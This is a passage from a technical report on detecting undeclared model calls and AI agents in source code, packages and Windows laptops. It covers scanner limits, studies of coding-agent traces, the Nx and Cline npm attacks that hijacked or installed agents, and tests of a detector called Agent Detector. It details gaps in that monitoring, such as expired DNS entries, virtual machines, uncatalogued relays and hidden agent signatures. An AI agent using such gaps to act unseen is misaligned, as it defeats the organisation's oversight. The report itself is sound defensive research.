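The Cyber Resilience Act covers some of this server software. Under the Act, remote data processing is part of a product if the manufacturer designed it or is responsible for it, and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. The server behind a mobile app would usually count, but a helpdesk that customers use only through a website generally would not. Even for the app, it is unclear whether the SBOM would have to list a model that another company hosts.

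Data protection law may be more useful to the helpdesk's customers. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a supplier that processes personal data for a customer needs the customer's authorisation before it has another company process that data. If the authorisation is general, the supplier must tell the customer about each new company so that the customer can object. A supplier that starts sending complaints to a new model provider should therefore name that provider. Customers learn much less if the supplier runs the model itself, or uses one from an authorised cloud company that already stores the complaints.

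The supplier's systems contain most of the evidence that the customer lacks, including DNS logs, API keys, bills from the model provider and the code that calls the model. Large customers can sometimes negotiate a right to have an auditor inspect these systems, but smaller ones usually cannot.

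## Finding model calls in source code and packages

A company can search its own repositories for model calls using static scanners, which read code without running it. An auditor with access to a supplier's code can do the same. A scanner can find a feature that nobody has used yet, which a network log cannot, and it can identify the line of code responsible. Canale and Soulis cite a count of more than 1.1 million public repositories that use an SDK (a library of ready-made functions) for language models.

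### What a scanner looks for

| Evidence | Example | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Imported AI library | `openai`, `langchain` | The import may remain after developers remove the feature |
| Service address | A model provider's host name | It may appear in documentation or a list of blocked sites |
| Model name | `bert-base-uncased` | Some models have everyday names, such as Falcon |
| Prompt text | "You are a helpful assistant" | It may belong to a test or a dataset |
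| Model file | A file ending in `.gguf` or `.safetensors` | The program may never load it |
| Agent instruction or tool file | `AGENTS.md`, `.mcp.json` | The developers may use an agent while the product does not |

Most scanners also search for API keys by their format. Canale and Soulis's detector reads only the configuration files in a user's profile, so it misses any MCP server that a project declares inside its own repository. Checking the tool files in the last row fills this gap.

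### Text, dependencies and data flow

Text matching compares every line of every file with a list of patterns. It works in any programming language but cannot distinguish a model call from a comment. *LLMs in Mobile Apps* (2025) searched GitHub for Android apps using terms such as "openai", "langchain" and "large language model". After automatic filtering, 622 repositories still had to be examined by hand. Words like "palm", "falcon" and "orca" caused particular trouble, and GitHub's search ignored the order of the words in "large language model". More specific terms help, but the results still need checking. *How Developers Configure LLM Inference* (2026) included exact function names from OpenAI's library in its search terms, but still treated the results as candidates because GitHub's search can return false matches.

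Dependency analysis reads the files where developers declare packages, as some SBOM tools do, and also follows transitive dependencies. It can therefore reveal a model library that nobody on the team chose, but it cannot show whether the program ever uses it.

Data-flow analysis parses code into a syntax tree and follows a value from a source, such as a file or a setting, to a sink, such as a network request or a shell command. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026) applies this method to skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code for agents. Its scanner can follow a value from one Python function to another. For JavaScript, TypeScript and shell scripts, it uses text patterns and reports a flow only if the source and the sink are in the same file. It can also miss flows in Python code that chooses which function to call while the program is running.

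This kind of analysis can also help identify an agent's loop, which is hard to confirm from outside. In the source code, a scanner may be able to follow the model's reply into a command, and the command's output into the next request.

*AgentFlow* (2026) presents a scanner that maps the parts of an agent program and the dependencies between them, and can turn the map into a bill of materials. It has rules for 143 constructs in five agent frameworks, including LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK. None of those rules would match the analyst's forty-line script, because it uses no framework.

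### A ten-line example

Suppose the helpdesk supplier's code contains this function, which sends a customer's complaint to another service and gets back a label such as "urgent".

```python
import os
import requests

url = os.environ["SERVICE_URL"]
key = os.environ["SERVICE_KEY"]

def urgency(complaint):
    headers = {"Authorization": f"Bearer {key}"}
    reply = requests.post(url, json={"input": complaint}, headers=headers)
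    return reply.json()["label"]
```

`requests` is a general-purpose Python library for contacting web services. The address and the key come from environment variables, settings that a program receives from the operating system when it starts.

| Scanner | What it reports | What it cannot know before the program runs |
|---|---|---|
| Text matching | No AI library, provider address, model name or prompt | Whether the unnamed service is a model |
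| Dependency analysis | The package `requests` | Which services the program contacts |
| Data-flow analysis | The complaint goes to the address in `SERVICE_URL`, and the function returns part of the reply | What `SERVICE_URL` contains |

Data-flow analysis gives the most useful result here, although its report does not mention AI. It shows that complaints leave the program and that the setting `SERVICE_URL` determines where they go. An auditor can then ask for the setting's value on the live system. The same ten lines of code make model calls if the value is a model provider's address, but not if it is the address of an old server that looks for words like "refund". The value may differ between the test and live systems, and an administrator can change it without changing the code.

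The program would be easier to notice if it used a provider's own library, because a scanner would report the import of `openai`. The destination of its requests would still be uncertain, because that library can also take its service address from a setting, and aggregators such as OpenRouter accept requests in the same format.

Sometimes the missing setting is in the repository, in a deployment file, and a scanner that reads the code and settings together can connect them. *λ_A* (2026), a paper on a formal language for describing agents, suggests how much this can matter. Its checker looks for faults in agents' configuration files. On real projects, 54% of its warnings were correct when it read only those files, and 96% were correct when it also read the Python code beside them. The checker wasn't looking for model calls, but with only the configuration files it had the same difficulty as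 a scanner that reads only half of the helpdesk's program.

### How well scanners perform

Published tests have mostly measured precision. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) searched for function calls that load a model from Hugging Face, ignoring comments and code that never runs. The researchers read the model's name from each call and checked that Hugging Face had a model of that name. This linked 12,180 GitHub repositories to 3,988 models. They inspected 50 of the links by hand and found them all correct, but with so small a sample the true precision could plausibly be as low as 94%. The method would probably miss a program that reads the model's name from a setting.

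*Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026) reports a larger check, of projects that offer free access to language models by relaying requests to other services. Researchers screened the code of 5,032 repositories for interfaces compatible with those of OpenAI, Anthropic or Gemini. After further analysis they provisionally included 510, and a manual review confirmed 507 of them, a precision of 99.4%. However, the repositories came from searches for phrases such as "free llm proxy", so relevant projects were probably much more common among them than in a company's ordinary code, where the same screening might produce a larger share of false alarms.

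Neither study measured recall, and *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* acknowledges that its screening may have overlooked projects. To measure recall, researchers would need a collection of programs whose model calls are all known, including the calls that scanners tend to miss. They could build one by running each program and recording its connections, but they would miss model calls in features that the test run did not trigger.

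Some scanners use a language model to read the code, which may help when the evidence is spread over several functions. The model can make mistakes, as Pepe and colleagues found with AIGen. The scanner in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* limits such errors by accepting a model's finding only when it comes with a quotation from the source code. A reviewer can check a quoted line in seconds, but this doesn't help find calls that the model missed.

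### What Rice's theorem rules out

Better scanners will miss fewer model calls, but no scanner can be perfect. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes rather than how its text is written. If some programs have such a property and others do not, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

Making a model call is an action and not a computed result, but a short argument gives the same conclusion:

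1. Suppose a scanner could always say correctly whether a program will ever make a model call.
2. Take any program P that only does calculations, and write a new program that runs P and then makes one model call.
3. The new program makes its call only if P finishes, so the scanner's answer would reveal whether P ever finishes.
4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the scanner cannot exist.

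The theorem does not rule out a scanner that works on most programs, or on any particular program that a company cares about. A scanner can answer "unknown" in difficult cases, and its designers can choose whether it errs toward missed calls or false alarms. For example, a scanner that flagged every program that can open a network connection, start another program or load a data file would miss very few model calls, but it would flag nearly everything. The theorem does not cover questions about the text itself, such as whether a file imports `openai`, and a scanner can always answer those.

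A company can also avoid having to predict what code will do by restricting how its developers write it. It could require every model call to go through one approved library and reject any other code that makes web requests. Reviewers would then check the source code for forbidden functions, which is much easier.

Scanners cannot classify the ten-line example because whether it calls a model depends on a setting outside the code, not because of Rice's theorem. A programmer can understand the function completely in a minute and still not know whether it calls a model, and unlimited computing power would not help.

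### Code that a model wrote

A search for AI in a repository may find code that calls a model or code that a model wrote, and the two are easy to confuse. A chatbot written by hand might make thousands of model calls a day, which matters to customers because their data may go to a model provider. A payroll program written entirely by a coding agent might never call a model. Signs that an agent wrote it matter more to the developer's employer, because an unapproved agent may have had access to the company's source code.

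Keyword searches mix up software that has AI features with code written by a model. *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (2026) describes a search of commit messages for ChatGPT, Claude, Codex, Copilot and DeepSeek. Among the repositories created in September 2025 that met the study's criteria, the share with a match ranged from 0.80% for Java to 6.1% for Rust. According to the study, a match may refer to an AI feature in the product and does not prove that a model wrote any code. The absence of a match does not prove that the code was written without a model.

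Coding agents often leave more specific traces than a name in a message. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) lists instruction and settings files, author and co-author lines in commits, branch names, and labels on pull requests (proposals to merge a change). On 20 October 2025, GitHub searches returned about 110,000 matches for the instruction file `CLAUDE.md` and 2.7 million for one Anthropic address in commits.

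Such rules go out of date quickly. `AGENTS.md` began as an instruction file for OpenAI's Codex, but dozens of agents now use it, so it no longer identifies the agent. Robbes and colleagues expect the rules to keep changing and have started a public list that other researchers can update.

### Why the estimate for GitHub is a range

*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of these traces, used 196 rules to look for 63 coding agents in 128,018 GitHub projects, each with at least 10 stars, 5,000 lines of code and 100 commits. It estimated that 22.20% to 28.66% of the projects had adopted coding agents by 21 February 2026.

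Agent files appeared in 12,861 projects. Another 2,606 had no visible agent files but named them in a list of files to keep out of the repository, bringing the total to 15,467 projects, or 12.08%. Of the remaining 112,551 projects, 12,951 had traces of agents in their commits or pull requests. Together, the two groups contain 28,418 projects, which gives the lower figure of 22.20%.

The higher figure allows for projects that left neither kind of trace. Among the 15,467 projects with file evidence, only 61.03% also had commit evidence. Robbes and colleagues assumed that commit evidence reveals the same share of users among the projects without file evidence:

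12,951 ÷ 0.6103 ≈ 21,220

(15,467 + 21,220) ÷ 128,018 ≈ 28.66%

Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. It requires the two kinds of evidence to be independent, which they probably are not here. A team that shares its instruction files may also be more willing to leave an agent's name on its commits. If so, commit evidence reveals less than 61% of the users among the other projects, and the true share is above 28.66%. But some teams may have added an instruction file and then hardly used the agent, which would make the estimate too high. Robbes and colleagues call it a very rough approximation, and the higher figure is not an upper limit.

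False alarms are a smaller problem. Robbes and colleagues checked about 400 files, 400 commits and 400 pull requests that their rules had flagged. They found no clear false positives among the files, eight among the commits and one among the pull requests, and 34 borderline cases. They had already dropped one rule, for a file called `CONVENTIONS.md`, because many teams use that name for advice to human developers. But they drew the samples from projects with both file and commit evidence, so the check did not cover the 12,951 projects with commit evidence alone, where a false positive is most likely to add a non-user to the total.

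Robbes and colleagues repeated the analysis in early April for *Agentic Very Much!* (2026). The estimate for the older projects had risen to between 26.46% and 32.89%. For 12,794 projects created after 29 August 2025, it was between 71.83% and 76.15%. Many of the new projects that used agents were themselves tools for AI agents, so the figure probably overstates use in ordinary new software. Many projects in both groups had no visible agent commits, and Robbes and colleagues could not tell whether agent activity was absent or hidden.

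A company that scans its own repositories faces the same uncertainty, because developers can turn off an agent's signature or commit its work under their own names, often just for tidiness. An instruction file is good evidence that someone set up an agent for the project, but a repository without one may still contain a lot of agent-written code.

### Packages that brought in agents

Developers can also install or run an agent without meaning to. In two documented cases, attackers added an install script to a popular package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. Such a script runs automatically when someone installs the package.

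On 26 August 2025, attackers used a stolen publishing token to release malicious versions of packages belonging to Nx, a software-building tool with about 6 million installations a week. The packages remained available for four hours, according to *S1ngularity*, the project's own account of the attack (Strumpflohner, 2025). The packages' script searched each machine for secrets, tried to use AI tools already installed there, and uploaded the results to public GitHub repositories.

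The script used the victim's agent and account, so it needed no API key or AI library of its own. A search for embedded keys or AI dependencies would have missed it. Text matching would have been more likely to find it, because the script contained a prompt and the names of the AI tools.

Nx's maintainers could tell that the releases were not theirs because the releases lacked npm provenance, a type of signed build record. Community members had also alerted them. But npm does not require provenance, so developers could still install the releases.

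The AI step of the attack often failed. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that about half of the victims had at least one AI command-line tool, and that the AI step stole data in under a quarter of cases. Some tools lacked working credentials, and Claude rejected almost a quarter of the requests. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations whose data had leaked, and the vast majority said they had not known they were affected.

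The other case involved Cline, a coding agent. On 17 February 2026, someone used a compromised token to publish version 2.3.0 of its command-line package. The security advisory *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (OSV, 2026) states that the only change from the previous release was an install script that added OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. The version was available for about eight hours, and developers downloaded it roughly 4,000 times. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day.

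A scanner that looked for model calls in Cline's main program would have found the same calls as in earlier versions. A tool that read only the package's declared dependencies would have missed OpenClaw, because the install script added it separately. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), the security company StepSecurity's own account, reports that the company flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. Earlier versions had come from an automated publishing system with provenance records, but this one came from a user account, had no provenance record and contained a new install script. The security researcher Adnan Khan discovered the problem independently.

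In both cases the main warning sign was an unusual release, which could be noticed without recognising an AI model. A company can look for such releases by comparing each new version's publisher, provenance and install scripts with those of the previous version. It can also wait before adopting new versions. StepSecurity sells a check that by default rejects package versions less than two days old, and a two-day wait would have avoided both attacks.

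Updating Cline did not remove OpenClaw. Anyone who had installed Cline 2.3.0 had to look for this second agent on their machine and uninstall it separately. A scan of the corrected Cline package would not have detected it.

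## Why behaviour on a computer does not identify an agent by itself

Canale and Soulis argue that behaviour on a computer cannot identify an agent by itself, and they published a test of this claim in November 2026. An agent's behaviour seems distinctive because it repeatedly contacts a remote service and runs commands in between. A detector on the computer can read which programs are running, which services they contact and which commands they start, whatever network the computer is on. Security products have long caught unknown malware from its behaviour, for example by detecting that a document editor has started a shell. A detector on the laptop could also have found the copy of OpenClaw that the Cline update left behind.

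### Behaviour, identity and twins

Canale and Soulis divide what a detector can observe about a running program into identity and behaviour. Identity is any text that names a product or service, such as an install path, a publisher's signature, a package name, a host name or an address range. Behaviour is everything else, including the processes the program starts, the files it touches, and the number, timing and volume of its connections. They count generic names such as python.exe and cmd.exe (a Windows shell) as behaviour, because they show what kind of process is running but not which product.

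If β(p) is the behaviour of a program p and ι(p) is its identity, two programs a and b are behavioural twins when β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b). The argument then runs as follows:

1. A purely behavioural detector f bases its answer only on β.
2. Some agent a has a harmless twin b, so β(a) = β(b).
3. The detector therefore gives both programs the same answer, f(a) = f(b).
4. It either misses the agent or raises a false alarm on the twin.

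An agent might contact a model's API every few seconds and pass commands to a shell that it keeps open. An ordinary automation script can behave the same way, except that it contacts a package index (a public service that lists downloadable code) instead of a model.

### How common twins are

The logic is sound, and Canale and Soulis themselves call the statement trivial. The statement applies only to detectors that ignore identity completely, so it doesn't cover a product that also reads a program's name or destination. Their borderline decision about python.exe makes no difference, because an agent and its twin can run in the same interpreter.

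A single harmless program that behaves exactly like an agent is enough to show that no behavioural detector can be perfect. Showing that such detectors work badly in practice also requires many harmless programs that closely resemble agents. Developers' laptops have plenty of these. For example, `npm install` downloads packages over an encrypted connection and runs their install scripts in a shell, and a code editor keeps several connections open while its built-in terminal runs commands.

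These programs resemble an agent in the structure of their processes and connections, but they may differ in timing and volume. Canale and Soulis concede that a richer behavioural detector could use such differences, for example by looking for the steady packets of a streamed reply or for a command that starts just after a reply ends. If a server replayed recorded replies at their original speed, a program using it could again match an agent exactly, but few ordinary programs connect to such a server. The argument therefore does not rule out a behavioural detector that is rarely wrong, though Canale and Soulis leave building and testing one to future work.

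Studies of web-browsing agents suggest what timing could add, although they observe the agent from the website and not from the laptop. In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) recorded 720 visits to a test shopping site, 72 by people, 432 by rule-following scripts and 216 by agents. Scripts and agents that used the same tools had identical JA4 fingerprints, but the median gap between requests was 395 milliseconds for scripts and 3,220 for agents. Four classifiers trained on 40 features of the visits averaged 95.8% accuracy. The best made no mistakes in 600 test visits, while the worst labelled 47 of the 360 script visits as agents.

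The scripts and agents in this test were closely matched, because they did the same tasks and some used the same tools. But the automated visits came from only nine program set-ups, and the classifiers had been trained on data from each of them doing other tasks. The classifiers may have learned to recognise those nine set-ups rather than agents in general. Xu and Li also consider request timing an unreliable indicator, because it is easy to alter.

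Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, also separated agents from people and bots, with a perfect F1 score for agents in all 30 training runs. They designed four features to capture the pauses while a model computes its next action, but still detected every agent after removing all four. The useful features reflected the browser-automation library, which does not produce the stream of small mouse movements that a hand does. A script using the same library without a model would presumably leave the same traces. The study could not test this because its bot data was simulated, not collected from real scripts.

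Timing can help identify the model, too. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) used actions and their timing to identify which of 14 models was driving a browser, with F1 scores of up to 96%. Accuracy fell to near chance when they changed the harness, the software that connects the model to the browser. All their traces came from agents, so they did not test whether harmless programs have similar timing.

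Timing can probably separate many agents from many scripts, but a classifier seems to need examples of the particular software, and nobody has recorded any for a script that an analyst wrote last week. On a laptop, the name of the remote service can often be read directly, and Canale and Soulis argue that this takes less work and is easier to explain than inferring the service from behaviour.

### Nine classes of agent and six layers of evidence

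Some agents are much easier to identify by name than others. Canale and Soulis sort agents and related software into nine classes and the evidence on a Windows laptop into six layers. The table lists the layers they consider the main source of evidence for each class.

| Class | Example | Main layers of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line coding agents | Claude Code | All except installation |
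| Desktop agents | Claude Desktop | All except runtime |
| Code editors built around AI | Cursor | All except runtime |
| Agents and assistants added to other editors | GitHub Copilot | Network, installation, configuration |
| Programs that run local models | Ollama | All six |
| Agentic browsers and AI browser extensions | Perplexity Comet | Identity, installation, history |
| Frameworks and SDKs | LangChain | Network, installation |
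| Home-made agents | A script that calls a model and runs commands | Runtime, network |
| Agent infrastructure | An MCP server | Runtime, configuration |

The classes overlap. Claude Code can run as an editor extension and start its own MCP servers, so one agent may belong to three classes.

The next table shows what each layer contains for the commercial agent and the short Python script that Canale and Soulis compared on one workstation.

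| Layer | Claude Code | Home-made Python script |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: program name, path, signature | claude.exe, recognised by its install path | Only python.exe |
| Runtime: related processes, command line, loaded libraries | Ran two kinds of shell | Ran one shell |
| Network: connections and listening ports | Connected to Anthropic's API addresses | Connected to Anthropic's API addresses |
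| Installation: program records, extensions, packages | An editor extension, an npm package and a launcher script | Nothing |
| Configuration: settings, MCP definitions, downloaded models | Folders in the user's profile | Nothing |
| History: traces of earlier use | Date of last activity in its project folder | Nothing |

Runtime and network evidence exists only while a program is running. The other four layers can show that someone installed or used Claude Code even when it is closed. After a Python script that runs an agent stops, an investigator searching those layers may learn that Python ran, but not that it was running an agent.

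Configuration files are useful because many agents keep theirs in predictable places. Claude Desktop, Codex and Cursor each store a list of MCP servers in the user's profile, and this list shows what tools an agent has even when the agent is not running. A setting that reroutes model calls can also reveal a relay that is missing from the catalog. For local models, the detector looks for programs listening on the ports that Ollama and similar software normally use, and for processes that have loaded a known library for running models.

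### Joining a connection to a shell

Canale and Soulis designed their program, Agent Detector, to combine identity with behaviour. In normal use, Windows starts it every hour. To find an agent that has no product name, it takes these steps:

1. It reads Windows' table of open connections, which gives each remote address and the process that owns the connection.
2. It searches the DNS cache for a model service whose name recently led to that address. If it finds none, it checks whether the address is in a range that a provider reserves for its API.
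3. It ignores browsers, whose traffic it leaves to the company's web proxy.
4. For each remaining process that is connected to a model service, it looks for a shell or interpreter among the processes that this process started, and among those that they started in turn.
5. If it finds one, it reports a probable agent with medium confidence.

Here is an invented example with three programs. Both remote addresses belong to shared content-delivery networks.

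| Program | Remote address | Name in the DNS cache | Process it started | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| python.exe | 203.0.113.40 | api.model-provider.example | cmd.exe | Probable agent |
| python.exe | 198.51.100.7 | packages.example | cmd.exe | No finding |
| notes.exe | 203.0.113.40 | api.model-provider.example | None | Low-confidence connection |

The two Python programs could behave identically, and only the name of the remote service distinguishes them. The notes program contacts a model but starts no shell, so it looks like a client without tools. If the provider had its own address range, the detector would report that connection with medium confidence even without a shell.

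The rule does not check whether the model's reply led to the command, so a program that uses a model to draft emails and separately opens a shell to install an update would also match it.

### The test on one laptop

Canale and Soulis tested the detector on 24 small programs on the first author's Windows 11 laptop. Twelve were synthetic agents, written in Python, Node.js and PowerShell. Most kept a connection to a real service open, contacted it every five seconds with an invalid key, and sent a harmless command to a shell each time. Together, the agents used model providers, an aggregator, an inference platform, a relay and an imitation local model server. One also started an MCP server, and another controlled a browser instead of a shell.

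Three more programs were the AI components described earlier, such as a client without tools. The other nine were harmless. Three were twins, which ran the same scripts as the agents but contacted the Python package index, the npm registry or Microsoft Graph. Five did ordinary development work, such as installing packages and copying a repository. The ninth repeatedly ran git, a version-control program, after inheriting a setting that contained the address of a model service.

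Canale and Soulis compared Agent Detector with three simpler methods. One looked only for the file names of known AI products. A narrow behavioural rule flagged any interpreter, such as Python, that had a connection on the standard encrypted web port and had started a shell. A broad behavioural rule applied the same two conditions to any program. The simpler methods checked about once a second for 24 seconds, while Agent Detector scanned three times in that time. Canale and Soulis ran the test five times as a standard user and five times as an administrator, and counted the majority result for each program.

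| Method | Agents found (of 12) | Harmless programs flagged (of 9) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known product names | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0.00 |
| Narrow behavioural rule | 9 | 4 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Broad behavioural rule | 10 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Agent Detector, standard user | 12 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Agent Detector, administrator | 11 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and `npm install`, and both missed the agent that used the local server and the one that controlled a browser. The narrow rule also missed an agent that ran under an unfamiliar program name. Among the laptop's own software, the broad rule correctly flagged Claude Code, but it also flagged the VS Code editor and Windows Explorer, which displays the desktop and folders. Agent Detector also reported all three components, which do not count towards precision or recall.

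The low precision of the behavioural rules depends partly on how many twins Canale and Soulis included. Without the three twins, each rule would have raised one false alarm among six harmless programs, and precision would have been 0.90 for the narrow rule and 0.91 for the broad one. The false alarms on `npm install`, VS Code and Windows Explorer are better evidence that the problem would occur in an ordinary office, because nobody built those programs to imitate an agent.

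Canale and Soulis give three reasons why the scores overstate their detector's performance. Two of its 12 detections occurred in only three of the five standard-user runs. They had also corrected the detector after seeing earlier results. One version had wrongly flagged the git program, and the next had missed all four agents whose providers used shared content-delivery networks, so these five programs were no longer a fair test of the final version. Finally, every scan ran within seconds of an agent starting, when the provider's name was usually still in the DNS cache. They add that with so few programs the confidence intervals overlap, and that the test cannot rank the methods.

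Canale and Soulis also scored generously by counting any medium-confidence report of a connection to a model service as a detected agent, even if the detector had no evidence that the program acted on the replies. Ten of the 12 agents also combined a connection with a shell, and another had an automated browser. The last, which connected only intermittently, counted as detected because of its connection alone. The client without tools produced the same kind of finding.

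The synthetic agents were also easier to pair with exact twins than real agents would be. Their keys were invalid, so no model streamed a reply and none of their commands depended on one. Canale and Soulis concede that streamed replies, and commands that depend on them, might distinguish a real agent from its twin. The test therefore supports their case against simple rules about processes and connections, but it does not show that every behavioural detector would fail.

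In a separate check of the real AI tools on the laptop, the detector gave the expected status for all nine. Three were running, two were installed but not running, three had been uninstalled but had left folders behind, and one was absent. With an earlier catalog, the detector had wrongly reported traces of the absent tool, GitHub's command-line agent, because an AI component of VS Code had started using the same folder. The expected results came from a script that reads the same kinds of records as the detector, so the check would have missed any tool that left no trace in those records.

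### What a scan misses as time passes

An hourly scan rarely happens seconds after an agent starts. To measure how a delay affects detection, Canale and Soulis ran agents that each kept one connection open to OpenAI, Mistral, OpenRouter or Groq, which all use shared content-delivery networks. They scanned every 15 seconds for six minutes in each of three runs. All 12 agents stayed connected throughout, but the detector identified the service in only 168 of 288 scans, and never after 295 seconds.

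The detector could no longer identify the service once the provider's name expired from the DNS cache. Entries for Mistral, OpenRouter and Groq lasted up to five minutes, and those for OpenAI lasted at most one minute. The detector could identify the OpenAI connection for 55 seconds in one repetition, ten seconds in another and not at all in the third. It did better when the agents closed their connections after each call, because they then had to look the name up again. It identified the service in 25 of the 31 scans that found such an agent connected.

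If an agent keeps its connection open and no program looks the name up again, every later scan will fail for the same reason, so eight scans in a day may do no better than one. Canale and Soulis consider a provider's own address range more reliable evidence, because it does not expire from a cache.

A second experiment used an agent that contacted Anthropic's API every ten seconds, closed the connection five seconds later and started a brief shell for each call. The detector scanned it 40 times at random moments over about seven minutes. The connection was open during 18 scans, and the detector reported the agent in 15, or 38% of the total. Four scans found the connection and the shell at the same time. If the provider had been on a shared network, where a connection alone is low-confidence evidence, the detector would have raised an alarm in about one scan in ten.

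Timing also explains the lower recall in the administrator test. The detector missed only this intermittent agent, because the scans and the agent's calls both ran on regular schedules that happened not to coincide. Administrator rights let the detector read more history and other users' processes, but did not help it find an agent that had no open connection during a scan.

In every run, the detector missed three further agents that tested known limits. One used a relay that was not in the catalog, one finished before the scan, and one ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose processes the main system does not list. The behavioural rules flagged the agent that used the relay, but they would also have flagged a harmless program that behaved the same way.

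### Continuous recording

A company can avoid some of these gaps by recording events as they happen. Sysmon can log each new process, connection and DNS lookup, and the process responsible. A rule could then flag any process that looks up a model service's name and later starts a shell. This rule would use the same two facts as Agent Detector. However, it could catch an agent that runs for only a few seconds, and it would not lose the name when the cache entry expires. The company would have to collect and store far more data, and would still need other tools to find agents that are installed but not in use. Canale and Soulis recommend this approach as a complement to scanning but did not test it.

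Research tools can record much more than Sysmon. *AgentSight* (2025) uses eBPF, which runs small, safety-checked programs inside an operating system's core, to capture both the decrypted text of model calls and the actions that programs request from the system. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) labels each exchange with a model and passes the label on to the processes, files and connections it affects. If an agent writes a file that an unrelated program uses an hour later, an investigator can still trace the result to the original model call. Bao and colleagues report that AgentSight fails in such cases, and that their tool slows the system by less than 8% on average.

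These tools address the weakness in Agent Detector's rule, which does not show whether a model's reply led to a command. The text of the messages would also distinguish most agents from other programs that behave the same way, since a request to a package index does not contain a prompt. But the tools have to read employees' prompts, which Agent Detector never does.

### Discovery from lists of products

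Commercial products mostly look for agents they already know. Microsoft lists 23 supported agents for Defender for Endpoint, including coding agents, desktop apps, editor extensions and OpenClaw. Discovery starts automatically on Windows machines that meet the requirements. For each agent, Defender shows the user, device, process and MCP servers, and whether the agent is set to approve its own actions. The approval setting is useful to know because an agent that waits for a person's approval is less likely to do unnoticed damage. Discovery does not raise alerts, so someone has to check the inventory.

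A separate page in Microsoft's admin centre covers fewer products. In August, Microsoft (2026) listed seven agents that the page could detect, but administrators could block only OpenClaw. Bitdefender's competing product recognises more than 50 agents, according to The Hacker News' *Product Walkthrough* (2026), which describes the product but does not test it. The product also lists local model programs and MCP settings without reading prompts or full files.

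A list of products works well for finding tools installed by well-intentioned employees, who mostly choose well-known ones. It gives an administrator the product's name and, unlike a search for current connections, can find a tool that nobody is using. But Canale and Soulis found no method described in the vendors' documentation for detecting an agent without a product name. In their test, the method that searched only for product file names found real tools on the laptop but none of the 12 synthetic agents.

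Microsoft's network-based discovery inspects traffic, links an agent's activity to a user, device and process, and labels the agent "shadow" if it is not registered with Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's identity system for agents. This is close to what this report means by "undeclared", because the label depends on registration rather than behaviour. An agent that the security team approved but nobody registered would still get the label.

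### Telling users or searching silently

When Agent Detector finds an unapproved tool, it opens a window that lists the user's AI tools, marks each as approved or not, and links to the company's AI policy. The user has to tick a box before closing the window. It returns after every scan that still finds the tool, because acknowledging the policy does not make the tool approved. The company records which version of the text the user accepted. However, Canale and Soulis point out that another program running under the user's account could create the same record, so the record does not prove that anyone read the text.

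Canale and Soulis favour notifying employees because a notice can help well-intentioned employees comply. Silent discovery gives the security team a list but does not tell employees which tools to use instead. They quote Microsoft's deployment guidance for discovering local agents: "end users are not notified or affected". Microsoft does notify users when Defender blocks an agent's action.

Notices make false alarms more disruptive. An analyst can dismiss a mistaken entry in a few minutes, but a mistaken notice interrupts someone who has done nothing wrong, and a rule that flagged `npm install` would interrupt developers all day. People who see frequent notices may also start ticking the box without reading. Canale and Soulis therefore suggest starting with a silent trial on a small group, to measure false alarms and complete the list of approved tools. They have not yet run this trial, and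 nobody knows how office staff would respond to the notices.

### European rules on monitoring employees

A company can tell all its staff in advance that it scans laptops for AI tools, even if the scans are silent, meaning that no window opens when they find one. According to the legal analysis by Canale and Soulis, European law requires this advance notice whether or not the scans are silent.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation, an employer needs a legal basis for collecting this data. Employers usually rely on their legitimate interest in keeping their systems secure, but public authorities cannot do so when performing their official tasks. Consent is rarely suitable because employees can seldom refuse their employer freely. Ticking the box in Agent Detector's window therefore shows that the employee received information, not that they agreed to monitoring.

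The employer must also tell employees about the data collection and gather no more data than it needs. Agent Detector records the names of tools but not prompts or the values of API keys. Even so, an hourly record of which agent is active gradually becomes a timeline of someone's working day. The employer has to decide how long to keep these records and who may search them. If the monitoring is likely to create a high risk to employees' rights, the employer must carry out a formal impact assessment before the monitoring begins. Canale and Soulis advise companies to assume that a scanner on every laptop requires one.

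French labour law also prohibits an employer from collecting personal information about an employee through a device that the employee was not told about beforehand. A company with at least 50 employees must inform and consult its works council, the elected body that represents staff, before introducing a way to monitor their activity. Any restriction on employees' rights must be justified by the work and proportionate to its purpose. The French data protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive, and expects employers to check that no less intrusive method would work. An hourly scan for tool names would probably be easier to justify than a system that records every prompt.

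The EU's AI Act gives employers a separate reason to inform staff. From February 2025 it required organisations that provide or deploy AI systems to take measures to ensure their staff understood AI well enough. An amendment in July 2026 replaced this with a duty to support staff in developing that understanding. A notice explaining the company's policy would be one such measure, but Canale and Soulis do not claim it would be enough. They also leave open whether an employer counts as the deployer of a tool that an employee uses without permission.

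## What changes when the model call belongs to an autonomous agent

A search for model calls and a search for agents produce different lists. A translation tool can make thousands of model calls a day without being an agent. A coding agent that nobody has opened this month makes no calls but is still installed on a laptop and has its tools. When an agent visits another organisation's website, that organisation sees only the visit, because the model calls go between the agent and the model's provider.

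After a single model call, a company mostly wants to know what data it sent out. After an agent runs, the company also has to find out which files the agent changed, which accounts it used and which programs it left running.

### What an agent adds

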